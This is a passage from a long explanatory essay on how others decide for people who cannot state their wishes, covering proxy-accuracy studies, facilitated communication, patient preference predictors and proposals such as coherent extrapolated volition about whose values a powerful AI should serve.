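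Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. In this scenario, 97.5% of the patients said yes, and so did 97.5% of the proxies. Two unrelated sets of answers with those proportions would match 95.1% of the time (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025). The proxies matched the patients 96% of the time, which is only 0.9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 4.9, so kappa is about 0.18.

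The other scenarios offered tPA or something else, either a procedure to remove the clot or a place in one of two kinds of clinical trial. The study's counts give these results:

| Choice | Proxies correct | Always giving the commonest answer | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| tPA or clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| tPA or a standard trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
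| tPA or an adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The proxies' average of 76.5% is higher than the 68% in the 2006 review, yet they lost to the commonest answer every time.

This comparison is a little unfair to the proxies, because nobody knows the most common answer until the patients have answered. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the three researchers who wrote the 2006 review, therefore tested a rule based on earlier surveys. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no numbers, the researchers went by whether it described the prospects in positive or negative terms. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the proxies in 78.4%. Both did well partly because the scenarios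 the researchers could use were probably easier than most.

On average, proxies who knew the patient did no better than a rule that ignored who the patient was. But the rule fails people whose wishes are unusual. In one American survey of 1,311 adults, 75% would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong about a man who would want that, even if he has often told his wife so. She could still be the right person to ask about him, even if she would be less accurate than the rule across a hundred patients.

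### Projection

When proxies guess wrong, they have often reported what they want themselves, which psychologists call projection. To detect it, researchers also ask the proxy what she would want for herself or for the patient, and check whether her mistakes match that answer. They have to look at pairs who want different things, because if Leonard and his daughter both dreaded dependence, she could correctly predict his refusal of antibiotics just by consulting her own feelings.

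In a study of seriously ill hospital patients, when relatives wrongly predicted whether the patient would want resuscitation, 62.5% of their predictions matched what they themselves wanted for the patient. The figure was 88.4% for wrong predictions about whether the patient would choose a longer life or pain relief. Each question had only two options, so about half of the wrong predictions would match by chance if the relatives' own wishes were evenly divided. The resuscitation result is therefore weak evidence that relatives project their own wishes onto patients, while the pain relief result is strong evidence.

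Projection matters most when relatives' priorities differ from patients' in a consistent direction. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compared priorities within 218 pairs of patients and family members. Not being a burden to others was important to 75% of the patients and 59% of the family members. Living longer was a priority for 37% of the patients and 52% of the family members. A relative who guessed a patient's wishes from her own priorities would therefore tend to choose more treatment than the patient wanted.

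Proxies make similar errors about daily life, which matters more than resuscitation to the residents of Ruth's home. In one of the studies that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, 267 pairs answered questions about 24 everyday values of people with cognitive impairment. The proxies generally knew which things mattered to the person, but underestimated how much 16 of them mattered. In another study, proxies underestimated the importance of social activities, of who provides help and of not being a burden. A member of staff might know that Ruth likes the pool and still give it up too easily on her behalf.

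Experience with life-sustaining treatment does not always make proxies more accurate. In the study of 300 pairs, proxies who had been through such treatment with someone before had less than half the odds of predicting correctly compared with those who had not, possibly because they were remembering the earlier patient.

### How a life looks from outside

Proxies also tend to rate a person's quality of life lower than the person does. For *Determinants of Child-Parent Agreement in Quality-of-Life Reports* (2007), White-Koning, Arnaud and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 500 European children with cerebral palsy, aged 8 to 12, and to their parents. The children's average ratings were higher than their parents' in eight of the ten areas of life it covered, about the same for emotions and lower for money.

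The gaps within families were often large. On average across the ten areas, 64% of pairs differed by more than half a standard deviation, or half the typical spread in the children's scores. Depending on the area, 29% to 57% of parents rated their child's life at least that much lower than the child did. Parents under more stress gave lower ratings, so some may have been partly describing their own lives.

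Sprangers and Aaronson's 1992 review of research on chronic illness found that proxies tend to rate patients' quality of life lower than the patients do. Family carers of people with dementia usually do the same. The review also found that proxies agree with patients most about things they can see. For example, a parent can see a child struggle with stairs more easily than she can tell how much the child minds.

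People who imagine having a disability may be even less accurate. Gerhart and colleagues (1994) found that 18% of emergency staff thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people with such injuries were glad. The staff were predicting their own feelings, not a patient's, but a doctor who expected patients to feel the same way would badly underestimate how many are glad to be alive.

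Such a gap does not prove that the proxy is wrong, because some people tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear, and someone with dementia may not remember a bad week. But if the question is how satisfied a person feels, her own answer is the best evidence available, and a lower rating from her daughter needs other support. The gap can also affect treatment. Clayton and colleagues summarise a Canadian study of 235 pairs in which proxies predicted the patient's choices less accurately when the two disagreed about the quality of life in the imagined condition.

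### Who was typing

In all these studies, the researchers could tell the person's answer from the proxy's. They could not do this with facilitated communication, because both answers were typed on the same keyboard. In this method, a helper called the facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm while that person types. Rosemary Crossley developed it in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University popularised it in the United States around 1990. People with autism or severe intellectual disabilities, some of whom had never spoken, seemed to produce fluent sentences and even school essays. Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, so courts needed to know who had written them.

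Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested whether typed words came from the user or the facilitator. Twelve people with autism and nine facilitators took part at a centre in New York State. The user and the facilitator each looked at a picture that the other could not see, and the user then tried to type the name of their own picture with the facilitator's help. If both saw a key, the word "key" could have come from either of them. But if the user saw a key and the facilitator saw a cup, "key" could only have come from the user and "cup" only from the facilitator.

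The users typed correct names only when they and their facilitators had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, no user named the picture he had seen, and several named the one that only the facilitator had seen. Many facilitators were distressed to learn that they had been choosing the letters.

Other researchers repeated such tests with similar results. The American Psychological Association resolved in 1994 that the method had no scientifically demonstrated support. In 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association called it "a discredited technique that should not be used". The association also advised against the rapid prompting method, in which an assistant holds up a board and the user points to letters on it. Hemsley and colleagues searched for research published since 2014 and reported in 2018 that they had found no new evidence that users wrote the messages themselves.

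Defenders of facilitated communication reply that tests make anxious people fail, that naming pictures is hard for someone who has trouble finding words, and that a few users have gone on to type without anyone touching them. They also cite Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996), who reported that after weeks of practice, some of 43 students could type words their facilitators had not seen. Critics doubt that the study's controls were tight enough.

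More recent defences mostly concern letter boards. In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) recorded the eye movements of nine non-speaking autistic people using a board held by an assistant. The users generally looked at the next letter before pointing to it, and the researchers argued that they did so too quickly to be following the assistant's cues. However, the assistants knew the questions and could work out the answers, so the study did not settle who wrote them in the way that Wheeler's picture test did.

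Anxiety and trouble finding words could explain why a user fails to type "key", but not why he types "cup". The tests are therefore very strong evidence that facilitators wrote the messages, but they don't show what the users would say if they had a method of their own. Some users may understand far more than anyone has been able to show. The safest way to find out is to use aids that nobody else has to hold or, where that is impossible, to keep the helper from knowing the answer.

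### Predicting preferences from data

Since a crude rule can predict what patients want as accurately as their relatives do, a better rule might be more accurate. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a "patient preference predictor" to 2007, although people usually credit Annette Rid and David Wendler, who formally proposed it in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about their treatment preferences, then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what a particular patient would choose.

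Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first such predictor with machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographic data, another information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6%. That accuracy is less impressive if most participants gave the same answer. If 65% did, for example, the predictor would gain less than 6 percentage points over always guessing that answer.

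Other researchers have tried language models. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, showed GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions, each a choice between two cancer treatments, and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right about 70% of the time. With only five sample answers, its accuracy was 53%, hardly better than chance. The 50 patients were synthetic, with answers generated from those of real patients. According to a later conference study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, accuracy of about 70% comes from data in which preferences are much alike, and it is still unclear whether a model can predict choices when patients' preferences differ, which is when a personal predictor is needed.

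The highest recent figure, 86.7% agreement between agent and owner, comes from the smallest study. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues had 15 people in Singapore train a GPT-4o agent to act as their proxy in five scenarios about resuscitation. Participants told the agent their preferences just before each scenario, so it mostly had to apply fresh instructions, whereas a husband has to recall or infer what his wife wants. Even so, six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy, and for people like them the alternative to an AI proxy may be a stranger. Much stronger models have replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these two studies may understate what is now possible.

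Critics of the original predictor argued that it would fail to respect patients even when its predictions were correct, because it would treat them as members of a group and ignore their reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, medical records or interviews. The output might cite, for instance, a message in which a patient told a friend that he would never want to live without being able to communicate. His family could then judge how much that remark should count.

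Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that families should read what a patient wrote instead of a model's prediction of what he wanted. If his files contain clear evidence of his wishes, turning them into a prediction removes context, such as an email's date, its recipient and any sign that he was joking. If they contain no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population while still sounding like him. She proposes a search tool that finds relevant passages and shows them to the family word for word.

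This is good advice about clear statements but less convincing about weak clues, such as forty remarks about hospitals, none of which would settle anything alone. A model might combine them better than a tired family could, and researchers can test whether it does. Earp and colleagues quote one commentator who says "let's build them and find out" about such disputes.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 proxies interviewed supported using such predictors. They wanted to decide for themselves how to use a prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. High average accuracy would not rule out such a bias. If 10% of patients belong to a community whose members all want the opposite of what everyone else wants, a predictor that is wrong about all of them and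 right about everyone else is still 90% accurate.

Accuracy would not settle Leonard's case either. A model trained on forty years of his letters could accurately describe the wishes of the surveyor who refused antibiotics, but his daughter would still have to decide how much those wishes should count against the pleasure Leonard now takes in his tomatoes.

### People who have never been able to answer

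These studies measure a proxy's accuracy by comparing the proxy's answer with the patient's own, which someone who has lost capacity cannot give. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may not give the answer she would have given before, because the illness may have changed her. They suggest testing relatives and predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing capacity, and using whichever method performs best. Applying the results to a woman in the early stages of dementia is a reasonable inference, because the people tested would include some much like her.

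The inference is much weaker for Ruth. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) considers whether a predictor could estimate what children will later want. Wilkinson and colleagues think it has most promise for children who will one day be able to decide, since researchers can wait and ask them. For children who never will, nobody can check any individual prediction, and no adult who was once in their position can speak for them. Data from other children would not solve this, because a severe impairment probably changes what a person values. They conclude that predictions of future preferences should have no formal role for this group, and that decisions should rest on the child's best interests, including what the child likes now.

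The cerebral palsy research had the same gap. Its 500 pairs came from a project that included 818 children, and the other 318 could not fill in the questionnaire. Their parents answered for them, and nobody knows whether those parents were also too pessimistic. They may have been less accurate, because their children could not correct them, or more accurate, because they had learned to notice small signs over years of constant care.

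Ruth's home could still test part of what its staff believe. Someone could film her face and shoulders after several trips to the pool and several to the park, hide anything that gave the place away, such as wet hair, and ask staff who had not been there which outings she had enjoyed. As in the picture test, staff who don't know where she has been can't read their own expectations into her face. If they repeatedly picked out the pool trips, they would be learning something from her behaviour. Staff could also predict whether she will go willingly to the minibus next Thursday, and then check.

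Such tests can show that staff read Ruth's behaviour consistently and can predict it. But if they all mistake excitement for pleasure, they will pass both tests and still be wrong about what she wants.

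## Whose values a powerful AI system should serve

A machine that could model Ruth's brain in enough detail might be able to tell whether she enjoys the pool or merely gets excited there. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that would model the minds of everyone alive. It would use these models to work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and thought better, and then act on the result. It would not need Ruth to answer a question within a few seconds.

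### From a wish to a volition

Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, starts with the example of Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that a diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. He has decided on A, but in a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. Giving Fred an empty box because he asked for it would not help him.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would alter its models of people, leaving the people themselves alone, in roughly these steps:

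1. It corrects the models' factual mistakes, such as Fred's guess about the diamond.
2. It lets them think for longer and follow arguments that the real people have not considered.
3. It reduces the influence of motives that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The killing is then not part of his volition.
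4. It lets the models influence one another, as people do when they grow up together.
5. It compares the results and acts where they agree.

Yudkowsky names three things that can make an extrapolated wish unreliable. "Spread" means that the AI cannot predict what the person would end up wanting. "Muddle" means that the person's wants contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. All three reduce the weight the AI gives a wish, and they reduce the weight of "do this" more than that of "stop". A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so the AI does not simply follow the majority. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of people who agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about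 pizza toppings. The AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting point. People's extrapolated wishes could replace it with other rules, or with no such AI. He was unsure whether the initial version should include his rules about how much agreement an action needs. He mainly wanted to stop programmers from imposing their own values. Ancient Greeks who built a superintelligence might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and people today may be making mistakes just as bad. He also hoped that including everyone in the process would give nobody a reason to fight over the AI.

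### Infants, mammals and the power to protest

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the process starts from, and Yudkowsky includes every living human. Arbital explicitly mentions very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and any frozen people whom doctors might one day revive. It gives four reasons for including people who have no power over the project:

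- Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems unfair.
- They will live in the future that the AI shapes.
- Their relatives might take offence if the builders left them out.
- "All living humans" is a simple boundary.

Arbital also gives three arguments against including other mammals. Humans could be wrong to think that animals matter so much, and if they are right, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Extrapolated animals might want things that would horrify us. And because some people care about animals and others don't, it is fairer for those who care to use some of their own influence to protect them. Arbital recognises that the first two arguments would also let the builders extrapolate only themselves, since they could be just as wrong about strangers. To explain why the base should include all humans but no other mammals, it adds that other mammals do not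 sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead or get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world.

An infant and Ruth do none of these things either. If having no power to help or protest were enough to exclude a cow, it would exclude them too, unless one of the four reasons distinguishes them from the cow.

The relatives' anger is a bargaining reason, because angry people can withdraw their support. It protects a baby with a large family much better than an orphan, and it might also protect a dog with a devoted owner. Carruthers similarly relied on people's love for their relatives when he argued that a social contract should cover every human being. Powerless people will live in the future, and that could be a bargaining reason in the case of infants, who may grow up to resent what the builders did, although by then they could probably do little about it. Ruth will never complain.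 As a reason of fairness, the fact that someone will live in the future applies at least as well to a young elephant as to a woman with advanced dementia.

The best bargaining argument for including all humans is that the rule is simple. If the builders excluded everyone who cannot state a preference, they would need a test, and people like Dom might fail it because the tester didn't know their signs. Any adult might fail it after a stroke. A selfish but cautious adult could therefore prefer to include all humans. But other boundaries are simple too. Most elections count only adults, and "all living mammals" is no harder to understand than "all living humans".

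So Ruth is included mainly because leaving her out is judged to be unfair, and someone has to make that moral judgement before the extrapolation begins. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he describes CEV as his attempt "not to be a jerk". But he then needs to give people who think it unfair to leave out animals a better answer than that animals cannot protest.

### Weighting people by their power

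A commenter on Arbital doubts that equal weight for every living person is the obvious compromise. A rich woman might propose weighting people by their present influence, an old-fashioned man might count everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might count future generations. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent a conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

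This is sound as a point about bargaining. When Ana, Ben and Cal divided their twelve units, Ana got half because she could secure three alone, and an investor who could fund a rival AI has the same kind of advantage. Ruth has no such influence, so her weight would be zero. A superintelligence might make the world so rich that the weights hardly matter. The commenter accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives, which probably covers Ruth, since providing a warm pool would take almost none of such an economy's resources. But many people also have wishes about how the rest of the world should be, and those wishes compete. Even in a rich world, Ruth would get her pool only if someone with influence wanted her to have it.

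Some defenders of basing an AI's values only on those of living humans distinguish between who matters and who gets a vote. They see living humans as a natural coalition because humans have to agree with one another about such an AI, but don't need the agreement of other animals. Anyone who cares about animals can bring that concern into the coalition. Counting each living person once is also an easy rule to agree on, whereas people who started adding trees, ancestors and gods might never agree on what to include.

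Nobody has to reach an agreement with Ruth either. A coalition of those whose cooperation the project needs would be much smaller than humanity, and sceptics expect a few powerful people to settle the matter among themselves. If the coalition instead includes all living humans, the need for cooperation does not explain why Ruth belongs to it.

The people who build the AI would also have a special role under one version of CEV. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of humanity would, even after extrapolation, endorse creating artificial people and hurting them. To guard against this, the AI would extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate those who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and let the contributors accept or reject the general result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out any extrapolated minds, or parts of them, that would disregard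 other people if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down.

Infants and Ruth would have some influence on the general result but no part in the contributors' vote. The second attempt might exclude them. A six-month-old with unchecked power would presumably ignore everyone else's welfare, so whether it included her would depend on how far the AI had extrapolated her mind before judging it.

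### A base of all sentient beings

Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes a base that includes every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. Moret compares the human-only base with two imaginary ones, one containing only the head of the AI company and the other only men. Nobody would accept a base of only men in the hope that they would decide, on reflection, that the AI should treat women as equals, because women would suffer if that hope turned out to be wrong. Moret thinks CEV puts animals in the same position, with less reason for hope given how humans treat them on factory farms. He worries most about suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if people spread wild animals to other planets or ran vast numbers of digital minds without knowing or caring that they could suffer.

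Moret considers the objection that including animals would be unfair to people who don't care about them. He replies that, in the past, those in charge would not have thought it unfair to exclude many powerless humans. He wants the builders to consider the moral reasons for including someone, whether or not powerful people accept those reasons. On this view, Ruth counts because she can be cold, frightened or happy, which gives her a firmer place than her relatives' feelings or a simple boundary would.

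| Proposal | Infants and Ruth | Other animals | People not yet born |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEV of all living humans | In the base | Count as far as humans would care about them | Count as far as living humans would care about them |
| Weighting by present influence | No weight of their own | No weight of their own | No weight of their own |
| Moret's base | In the base | In the base | In the base once they exist |

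Moret adds future beings to the base only when they come into existence, because an AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create huge numbers of minds with easily satisfied wishes. Under his rule, the beings already in the base decide which new ones the AI creates, and they can foresee that the newcomers will have a say. The rule would not stop a company from copying a digital mind a billion times before the AI started, to control the result.

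Moret doesn't claim that anyone should try to build his version. An AI that valued digital minds but misjudged their suffering could create enormous numbers of miserable ones. Pushing for his proposal against strong opposition could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than under CEV.

### What designers have to decide first

Builders who use any of these bases have to choose it themselves. Baum argues that this is unavoidable, because an AI cannot ask society who should count until someone has decided whom it should ask. Designers must also decide how to measure and aggregate people's views, so they cannot "let the AI figure it out". Those who don't want to impose their values on others can at best impose less, and they cannot avoid ethical decisions altogether. Yudkowsky concedes much of this when he writes that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

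The choice of who has standing can affect the result. Baum thinks children lose little by being left out if their parents are included, but he also notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so leaving them out could bias an AI's values. Including parents who disapprove of homosexuality would do little to protect their gay teenager. Including parents protects infants better, since infants have no such opinions. Ruth will probably outlive her parents, so including them would protect her less well.

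When designers cannot measure someone's values directly, they may need a proxy. Baum says they must then decide who the proxy will be and how to measure the proxy's answer. For example, Ruth's proxy might write on a form that Ruth values quiet, yet keep taking her to noisy places because she seems to like them. Designers could observe a cow or scan its brain, but Baum points out that they don't know what it is like to be a cow, so they would have to make sweeping assumptions to interpret the results. Ruth's brain is human, so the assumptions would be smaller, but someone would still have to make them. Someone would have to interpret even a perfect model of her brain, and that person would in effect be her proxy.

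These choices are open to abuse. Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that designers could pick whichever ethically defensible rule produced the outcome they wanted. They could also ask loaded questions or give standing only to their allies. Outsiders could still change the result after the designers set the rules. If the AI counts only living people, for instance, someone could kill people with rival values. If an AI misread Ruth, the error would be especially hard to detect because she would never complain.

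A poor aggregation rule can be disastrous even if everyone is honest. Arbital discusses a parliamentary model, suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each participant can concentrate a limited amount of influence on the issues that matter most to them. In its original form, the participants bargained knowing that if they failed to agree, one of them, chosen at random, would become dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a problem with this fallback. Suppose 1% of participants sincerely want to torture everyone else, and that for the others the best future is worth 1, a peaceful existence 0, and torture −100. Without an agreement, the others can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to give the would-be torturers everything in return for a peaceful existence. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should use this fallback.

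### Whether a human base would correct itself

Defenders of CEV can accept that someone has to choose whose wishes the AI extrapolates and reply that the process can correct a bad choice. Yudkowsky suggests that the majority's extrapolated wishes might include extending citizenship to chimpanzees in a later round. On this view, the AI will discover and repair any omission that humanity would regret after thinking about it, and if humanity would not regret leaving animals out, Arbital concludes that including them "wasn't right" in the first place.

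That conclusion would not persuade anyone who had been left out. A base made up only of men could apply the same test to the exclusion of women, and it would pass by its own standards whatever the men decided. The reply is more convincing as a prediction that extrapolated people would be kind, but then it depends on how many of them care and what the others stand to gain.

Suppose 100 members of the base each have 10 points to assign, and the AI does whatever gets the most points. Five of them care deeply about 20 beings outside the base. If no one else cares what happens to these beings, the five can protect them with a single point. Arbital predicts something like this for animals, since few people would gain much from hurting them in a world run by a superintelligence. But if the other 95 members each gain a little from exploiting the 20 and assign one point to it, the five will lose 95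 to 50 even if they use all their points. If the 20 had been members, they would have had 200 points, and the five could have used theirs for something else.

A human base would therefore probably correct an omission that benefits nobody, but it might well fail to correct one that benefits the majority. Even when it succeeds, the people who care about the excluded have to give up something of their own, as Ben did when he fed Cal from his share. Arbital considers this fair to the people who don't care. It would be fair if protecting animals were a hobby, like collecting stamps, but it is much less fair if animals have claims of their own, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

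The power to revise the base could also be used to remove people already in it. Yudkowsky admits that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and sees no way to rule this out without taking the decision away from humanity. Ruth could start as a member and be removed in the next round.

### An infant, Ruth and Leonard in the model

Yudkowsky discusses infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease when he explains why the AI should not just carry out each person's volition separately. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult, and he says that idea exists only in the infant's genes and parents. If the AI extrapolated the infant alone, it might produce what he calls a super-infant, presumably a far more capable mind with an infant's concerns. He would prefer to let the wishes of a large majority keep infants on course to become ordinary people.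 He doesn't find the moral answer obvious, and imagines a later civilisation asking what right he had to judge.

His preference is sensible, but it means that other people determine how the infant's mind develops. Correcting her factual beliefs changes little, because she has so few, and she has no idea yet of the kind of person she would like to be. Nearly all of the change in her would come from growing up with others. She would acquire different religions and politics in different families, so her possible wishes on these subjects would vary too much to count. But almost any adult she might become would be glad that someone had fed her and kept her out of pain. The infant would therefore contribute only a few, very clear wishes to the result.

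Ruth is already an adult, so her mind will not develop further in the ordinary way. The AI could make small changes to its model of her. If Ruth understood that the cold changing room leads to the warm water, she might stop pulling away from her swimming costume, and it would be reasonable to call this her own wish. But to learn what she would want for the whole world, the AI would have to give the model language, abstract thought and values to weigh against one another. The many ways of doing this would probably produce different opinions, and nothing in Ruth's present mind would show which were hers. New York's highest court faced a similar difficulty with John Storar, who had never been competent, and refused to ask what he would have chosen. Yudkowsky himself jokes that someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode its waving leaves and call the result Fred's volition.

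Roman Yampolskiy fears that CEV would replace humanity with an improved version of itself. Moret answers that the AI would change only its models of people, so the real people would survive. That is a good answer to Yampolskiy's fear, but it doesn't show that a heavily altered model represents the person it was based on.

Moret thinks that real people, if enhanced, could remain the same individuals under conditions he takes from Bostrom. The changes would have to be gradual and preserve old abilities, memories, relationships and many basic desires, and the person would have to choose each step freely. An adult who spent fifty years reading and arguing might meet all these conditions, but Ruth could not choose the steps. For beings like her, Moret mentions a weaker requirement, that the process must not undermine their control over their lives.

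Even if the model of Ruth met that requirement and counted as the same person as her, its opinions might not be hers. A woman of forty is the same person as the baby she once was, but the baby did not hold her views on taxation.

Leonard, the retired surveyor who once refused antibiotics in writing, has the opposite problem, because he has two sets of wishes. An AI that started from his brain as it is today would find a man who enjoys watering his tomatoes. Since the AI is supposed to model a better-informed Leonard, it might restore his memory of signing the statement and of his reasons. The modeled Leonard could then refuse antibiotics again. When the AI's designers decided which memories count as knowledge, they could also settle, without noticing, which set of wishes should prevail.

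More reflection doesn't always lead to better values either. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the conclusion that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Benatar can at least defend his reasoning, but if the AI's model of Ruth led to an equally strange conclusion, she could neither defend nor reject it.

A safer approach would extrapolate Ruth only a little, for things like the changing room, and let a trustee look after her interests on everything else. Yudkowsky's idea of distance supports this, since she could understand hardly any of the wishes of a heavily altered model of her. But CEV would then only measure her everyday likes and dislikes better, and she would still depend on a proxy for larger questions.

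### Principles and roles instead of wishes

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that an AI should do what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or society. People disagree about the definition, so choosing principles for the AI requires a fair method. Political theory offers three, which differ in what they can do for people who cannot state their preferences.

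**Overlapping consensus** is Rawls's term for people with different religions and philosophies accepting the same principles, each for their own reasons. Human rights are a promising candidate for such principles, and Ruth has them whether or not she can claim them. But people agree more widely on rights against violence and interference than on rights to goods and services. An AI that followed only the most widely accepted rights would not hurt Ruth, but it might not help her get to the pool, which takes a minibus and two members of staff.

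**The veil of ignorance.** If the people behind Rawls's veil were choosing principles for AI and might turn out to be Ruth, they would have a strong reason to insist that the AI benefit the worst off. As in Rawls's original version, the argument protects her only if the theorist counts her among the people they might turn out to be.

**Social choice.** Designers could combine people's views with a formula or let people vote on principles. Either way, they would need a view from each person, and Ruth's would have to come from a proxy.

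Zhi-Xuan and colleagues examine a theorem of John Harsanyi's that supporters of adding up preferences often cite. It assumes that everyone's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that the AI's do too, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever all the people do. If people also share the same beliefs, the AI's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum of theirs:

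U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An AI that gave Ruth a weight of zero could satisfy all these conditions, because it would still agree with the group whenever the group was unanimous. Harsanyi needed a separate argument, based on a veil of ignorance, to conclude that the weights should be equal. Even if Ruth had an equal weight, someone would still have to work out her utility function.

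Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against making preferences the target at all. People build their preferences out of values and reasons, and they adapt them to what is available, so someone who has spent years in a bleak institution may have stopped wanting anything better. Asking what people would want if they were better informed helps when they are wrong about facts, but not when their values themselves change, because neither the old values nor the new ones need be better informed.

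They propose many AI systems with different roles. Each would follow norms that everyone with a stake in that system has negotiated and accepted. Their model for a general-purpose AI is a good assistant, who stays uncertain about what the user wants, doesn't assume that a preference from one setting holds in another, and respects other people's values as well as the user's. This assistant would be much more cautious with Ruth than a machine that extrapolated her opinions about the future of humanity.

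Suppose Ruth's home used an AI system to draft the monthly activity plan. Residents, families and staff might agree that the system must never record silence as consent, that it must schedule several trials of an activity before dropping it, and that it must alert staff when a resident starts withdrawing from an activity she used to enjoy. They could accept these norms without agreeing on what Ruth wants, and the system could follow them without a model of her mind. For someone like her, this is probably the most useful of the proposals, because it requires the least knowledge of what she would think.

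The norms would still come out of a negotiation that Ruth could not take part in. If the manager and the software company agreed to drop the trials because they took too much staff time, she would need someone in the negotiation with the power to refuse.

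## Public input to AI models and AI systems as proxies

AI companies have mostly set the norms for their systems themselves. When they have consulted the public, they have usually asked a sample of people questions online and then decided what to do with the answers.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns from a large amount of text. Its developers then adjust its behaviour, often by asking people which of two responses they prefer and training the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, the model instead criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. Developers therefore have to choose whose preferences or which principles to use, depending on the method.

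### An online vote on principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write such a list. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements in English. The organisers removed duplicates and any statements they considered irrelevant, which might have included a question like Alec's about France.

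Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how similar their opinions were. To favour statements that both groups liked, the organisers used a score that roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.36, while one with 65% support in both scores about 0.42. Like Nash's bargaining rule, which also multiplies, the score protects only people who take part.

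Anthropic trained one experimental model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, point out that the two sets of principles overlapped little, yet Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. They class the exercise as consultation, because participants gave their views but had no power over the final model.

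The principle Anthropic adopted favours responses that are "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". This could help Dom if he uses a chatbot. It also shows that voters may look after people who cannot vote, as Ben looked after Cal. But Anthropic cannot learn from it what Ruth herself wants, only what the voters want for her.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining many people's values only moves the moral judgement elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who wrote about standing and measurement.) In Anthropic's exercise, some of that judgement went into deciding which statements were irrelevant and how to score the rest.

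### Ranking a chatbot's answers

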